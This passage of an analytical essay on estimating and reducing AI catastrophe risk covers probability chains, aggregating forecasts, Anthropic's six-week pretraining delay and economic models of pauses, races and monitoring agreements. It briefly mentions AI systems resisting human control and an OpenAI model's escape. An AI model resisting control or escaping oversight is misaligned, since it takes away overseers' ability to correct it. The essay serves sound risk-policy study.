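Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out any significant risk. Each story has its own difficulty. AI is attracting a lot of talent and money, which makes a plateau less likely. A ban would need agreement among countries that all want AI's benefits. AI systems may compete with people for resources and may have reason to resist human control. The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable oversight has to be.

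It is much less clear whether 75% is unreasonable, particularly to someone impressed by how often new technologies disappoint. Keeping the figure at 75% for the later protections is harder to justify. If competition between companies has already prevented a ban, it will probably also leave less time for work on alignment and oversight. Lowering the last two figures from 75% to 50% for that reason raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 0.4% to 1.6%.

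Their question also covers a few thousand years and includes outcomes in which people survive but lose the ability to direct their own lives, so a fair estimate should be higher than an estimate for extinction by 2100. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years.

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, the result can depend on whether those steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 33%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 67%. The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration took the second approach, arguing first that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Either calculation is correct only if the outcome requires every step. Carlsmith's chain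 of steps to disaster leaves out, for example, a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to make a virus. Breaking the problem into steps can show where two people disagree, as Bengio's poll does, but it doesn't make up for a lack of evidence about the steps.

### Mean and median

Once forecasters have given their answers, someone has to combine them, and with answers this far apart the method matters a great deal. Take the simplest case, in which one person finds two accounts of AI equally believable. On the first the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and on the second it is 0.01%. The person's overall probability is

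(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 0.01%) ≈ 5%

The 5% figure can seem wrong because it matches neither account and the reassuring account has almost no effect on it. The effect is small for the same reason that a safety report's one-in-a-billion figure matters less than the chance that its argument is flawed. Changing the credence in the higher figure from 50% to 5% would lower the answer to about 0.5%, so objections to the result are best directed at how much credence the alarming account deserves.

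An alternative is the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 10% × 0.01%, or about 0.3%, midway between the two figures in orders of magnitude. Using it is a mistake for someone who thinks that one account is true and the other false, because there is a 50% chance that the risk they face is 10%. It might be sensible if the figures were two rough measurements of the same quantity, each equally likely to be too high or too low by some factor.

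A panel's forecast can also depend heavily on whether it is reported as a median or a mean. If 51 members say 0.01% and 49 say 10%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is 4.9%. If two members of the majority switch to 10%, the median jumps to 10% while the mean rises only to 5.1%. Medians are popular because a few careless or exaggerated answers, such as a 99% entered as a joke, can't distort them. But the median doesn't reflect how high the minority's estimates are. When the minority is large and well informed, a government that plans around the median is betting that the minority is wrong.

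Taking the mean of a panel's forecasts implicitly assumes that each member is equally likely to be right. Averaging the two sides of the 2023 collaboration gives about 10%, but the institute picked those 22 people because they disagreed, not to represent informed opinion. The concerned group gets half the weight only because it made up half the panel. A decision-maker who uses the mean has to choose the weights deliberately, and the evidence gives little help, since it has so far found no link between how worried forecasters are and how accurate they are.

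If the weights given to different accounts of the risk are defensible, the mean is the right input when a decision's benefit is proportional to the risk, as in an ordinary expected-value calculation. The mean is not enough when the benefit also depends on which account is true. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, and a safety measure would remove 1% of the risk in the first case, because the problem is then very hard, and 20% in the second. The measure would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 0.002 in the second, or about 0.05 on average. Multiplying the average risk (5%) by the average share removed (10.5%) gives about 0.5 points, which is ten times too high.

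## How much any action changes the risk

Suppose AI had a 20% chance of killing all of humanity this century, and nothing anybody did could change this. Money spent on prevention would then be wasted. Now suppose the risk was only 0.5%, but a $10 billion programme would halve it. The programme would save about 20 million lives in expectation. Even if the United States counted only its own 330 million people and valued each life at $10 million, the expected benefit would be $8.25 trillion, more than 800 times the cost.

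The programme's value comes from its marginal risk reduction, which is the change it makes to the probability of catastrophe:

expected lives saved = (risk without the action − risk with it) × lives at stake

The total risk limits how much any action can reduce it, since a 0.5% risk can fall by at most 0.5 percentage points. The total can also affect other choices. For example, someone who believed there was a 20% risk that nobody could change might reasonably save less for old age. But the total doesn't show how much of the risk an action would remove, which is why Jones's model includes a separate figure for the effectiveness of spending.

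### One person's chance of averting a catastrophe

People who work on AI safety sometimes deny that they are victims of a Pascal's mugging because they think catastrophe is quite likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, rejects this defence. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The offer is a Pascal's mugging even though the chance of hell is 50%, because handing over your wallet is very unlikely to change how the coin lands.

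Suppose a stranger offers protection from hell in exchange for a wallet. Even if the chance of hell is high, nobody should accept, because the chance that the stranger can do anything about it is minute. Similarly, someone choosing a career in AI safety needs to know the chance that their own work will avert a catastrophe.

Thornley thinks this chance is high enough. He says the outcome is still unsettled, and that his readers are at most about four steps away from the presidents and company heads who have the most influence over it. His readers can influence these leaders through a chain of other people.

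But someone four steps from a president still has little chance of changing the president's mind. If a message has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each step, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the president and having an effect. If the new decision then has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, the total is 1 in a million, which is the threshold Gregory Lewis set in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*. If the chance at each step is 1 in 100 instead, the total is 1 in 10 billion. Thornley's conclusion is plausible for someone who advises a minister or works at a leading AI company, but he gives little reason to think it holds for everyone.

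A commenter on Thornley's post objects that people who cite the high risk are usually talking about what governments should do, and assume that a government could reduce the risk. Thornley agrees that this assumption is safe for the American government, but it is much more doubtful for one person.

Tiny contributions can add up. Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety would together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each would reduce the risk by 1 in a million, saving about 8,000 expected lives. If they all gave up because 1 in a million seemed too small to matter, 80 million expected lives would be lost. This is a good reason for a government or foundation to fund the whole group, but a weaker reason for one more person to join, because the next recruit may add much less than the average.

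### What would support a tenth of a percentage point

Gowers estimated that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, but he did not argue that mathematicians could achieve that cut. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute Gowers advises, admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

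To support the figure, someone would have to explain how a theorem could prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that the risk is 10%, and that the institute has a 10% chance of finding something useful in time that nobody else would have found. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that AI companies would use it, and that it would then remove a fifth of the risk. The reduction is

10% × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 percentage points

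These inputs are invented, but none is absurd. Halving the last three would lower the result to 0.0125 points, or about a million lives. The institute is only a few months old, so it has no record to show which set of figures is closer to the truth. The history of similar fields might help, such as how often mathematical results in cryptography have led companies to change their products, and how long this took.

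The institute could justify its budget by reducing the risk by far less than 0.1 points. If it cost $50 million in total and each life is valued at $10 million, it would only have to save five lives in expectation, which means lowering the risk by about 1 in 1.6 billion. But nobody could tell a reduction that small from an increase of the same size, and the institute could raise the risk by making a discovery that helps companies build more powerful systems sooner. The case for it therefore depends on a plausible account of how it would do substantial good, which multiplying a tiny probability by eight billion lives can't provide.

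### What Anthropic's six-week delay achieved

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Dario Amodei said the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

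The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause of one training run would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay is much shorter than the pause because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thinks the project's model underestimates the delay slightly.

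Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, and Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how long these waits would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
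| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

A waiting period does more than a single delay because it applies again to each new model. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The range of possible results is also wide. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate similar delays to superintelligence, of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. They note that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

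These delays are shorter than Amodei hoped for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

None of the figures is an estimate of risk reduction. A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time well. If the six weeks produced no improvement in security or alignment, a delay of two or three days would probably reduce the risk very little. Anthropic's delay could also help in ways that can't be counted in days. If better security stopped a thief from stealing the next model, that might matter more than a later arrival date.

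### Turning time into safety

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to calculate what extra time is worth. The paper models an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at nearly all mental work. In the model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which has a 75% chance of happening if companies go at full speed. Running powerful systems and building stronger ones both add to the risk, and knowledge from safety research reduces it.

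Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the chance of catastrophe at each moment. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.386. A short pause in development lowers H, for each month it lasts, by about

m × A − w

Here m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces later danger, A is the danger still to come, and w is the danger of running the existing systems for another month. At the start of the period, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a one-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

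A pause helps less the later it begins, because the systems are by then more dangerous to run and less of the danger is still to come. A pause that begins after about 16 of the 18 months, with the usual amount of safety research, does more harm than good. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at any time only prolongs people's exposure to the danger.

The model's most important input is a guess. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside assessors and limits on each company's risk could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and chose m to match. Because the model assumes that pauses work, it can't be evidence that they do. It shows what follows if the guess is right, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

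In a second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers moving computing power from paying customers to safety research, with the shift concentrated in the early months. Gan finds that this lowers the risk from 75% to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the period. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The policy removes about half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but the risk falls by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. If the policy also removed about half of the hazard when the risk started at 2%, the risk would fall by about one percentage point.

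### How a safety measure could raise the risk

A company that slows down may let a less careful rival catch up. A third paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a second country that starts six months behind the leader and keeps racing. A limit on monthly risk lowers the danger posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, but raises the danger posed by both countries together from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most powerful, so the rival has time to build equally dangerous ones.

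The table shows the chance of catastrophe from either country under several policies. The first column of results covers the case where the danger ends when one country finishes, for instance because the winner can control the other's systems. The second covers the case where the other country finishes too.

| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
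| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits research to 5% of its computing power and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The 12-month pause lowers the risk by 51 percentage points under the first assumption but by only five under the second. Anyone who cites the 29% figure is therefore assuming that the winner's success makes everyone safe.

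These calculations assume that the rival follows a fixed path, but a real rival might respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Even when that rate is almost as fast as the firms' maximum speed, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by slowing down alone. Faster safety research might make a race less dangerous without ending it.

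Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne describe a danger that doesn't depend on rivals. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a broken ankle into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

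- AI will certainly cause a serious failure at some point, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people;
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be;
- safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful;
- people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't make AI safer in this way. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

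An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt this because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and because preventing harm takes precision while causing it doesn't. Even if safety usually kept up, it might fall behind briefly when a single failure would be disastrous.

A better reply is that the argument focuses on the first failure when people should care about all of them. Cappelen and colleagues give an example of this themselves. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will be far worse because it will hit the town, but you will still have saved 2,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the later attacks may not be certain. If the village's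 destruction would lead the town to protect itself, the choice is harder.

The main question is how much people would learn from a small disaster. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but that an earlier accident with 10,000 deaths would frighten governments into precautions that lower this to 8%. A measure that only prevents the accident saves 10,000 lives but adds 160 million expected deaths. If the measure also makes powerful systems safe enough to bring the risk below 8%, it is worth having. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller disasters to serve as warnings, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

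People can also get warnings without letting anyone die, by testing systems in controlled settings, investigating near misses and requiring companies to report incidents. The OpenAI model's escape was a warning of this kind. Measures that limit damage are also easier to defend. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell. The AI measures most like chalk make a system reliable enough for people to trust it with more power but leave its worst failures as likely as before.

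A policy can also fail because of the people who run it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that letting companies advance only when they can show that doing so is safe would be ideal if done well. But judgements of risk are subjective, so this approach is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than fixed limits on computing power would be.

### When it pays to learn first

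Doubt about whether a measure would lower or raise the risk quickly reduces its expected benefit. Someone who is 60% sure that a measure would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and 40% sure that it would raise it by as much, should expect it to lower the risk by only 0.02 points. That doubt makes it more valuable to find out which is true before acting.

Economists measure the value of information by how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with it than without it. Suppose that the measure above would cost the United States $100 billion. With 330 million lives at $10 million each, a change of 0.1 points in the risk is worth $3.3 trillion. Acting at once then has an expected value of

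(0.6 × $3.3 trillion) − (0.4 × $3.3 trillion) − $0.1 trillion = $0.56 trillion

A government that first learned from a study whether the measure would help would go ahead only if the answer was yes. There is a 60% chance that the measure would help, and the gain would then be $3.2 trillion after costs, so the expected value with the study is $1.92 trillion. The study is therefore worth up to $1.36 trillion. The table also covers a study that is right only 80% of the time, and a government that starts out 95% sure.

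| Chance that the measure helps | Act at once | Decide after a perfect study | Decide after a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.56 trillion | $1.92 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| 95% | $2.87 trillion | $3.04 trillion | $2.87 trillion |

The less reliable study is worth about $700 billion to the first government and nothing to the second, which would go ahead whatever the study found. Information has value in this sense only if it could change the decision.

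The calculation assumes that the measure will still be available, and just as effective, when the study ends. If it might not be, the government has to multiply the value of deciding later by the chance that the option remains. At 60% confidence, a perfect study is worth waiting for unless the chance of losing the option is above 71%. At 95% confidence, acting at once is better even if that chance is only 6%.

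Governments could lose the option in several ways. Once a company has released an open model, nobody can recall every copy. In Gan's first paper, three-quarters of the danger arises in the last three of the 18 months, so a pause no longer helps if a regulator waits 16 months for better evidence. In Gan's main example of an agreement between two countries to pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if the other stopped, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Each country would then have so little time to respond to cheating that, at the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement could not begin.

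How much a government should pay for information also depends on what it is trying to decide. Gan finds that a regulator usually loses little by fixing the shares of computing power before knowing how productive safety research is, unless that research also makes AI more capable. But a regulator who wants to guarantee both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year needs much better evidence. Under one policy Gan considers, customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years if the regulator allows for safety research being only 69% as productive as assumed. They would lose 4.1% under a similar policy if the regulator knew that the assumed figure was right.

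It is possible to act and learn at the same time. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. Governments can also pay to keep an option open without using it yet. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask it to slow the research immediately. One signatory warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse." IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds that the risks are still poorly understood but some preparation is justified, and recommends that the United States and China prepare ways to verify each other's restraint.

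Gan's third paper suggests how much such preparation might be worth. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can pull ahead. In the main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this rises to about 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, they never have reason to start. These durations depend on assumed values for what each country would gain or lose, but research that makes monitoring cheaper would help across a wide range of those values. That research has to happen before the countries need the agreement.
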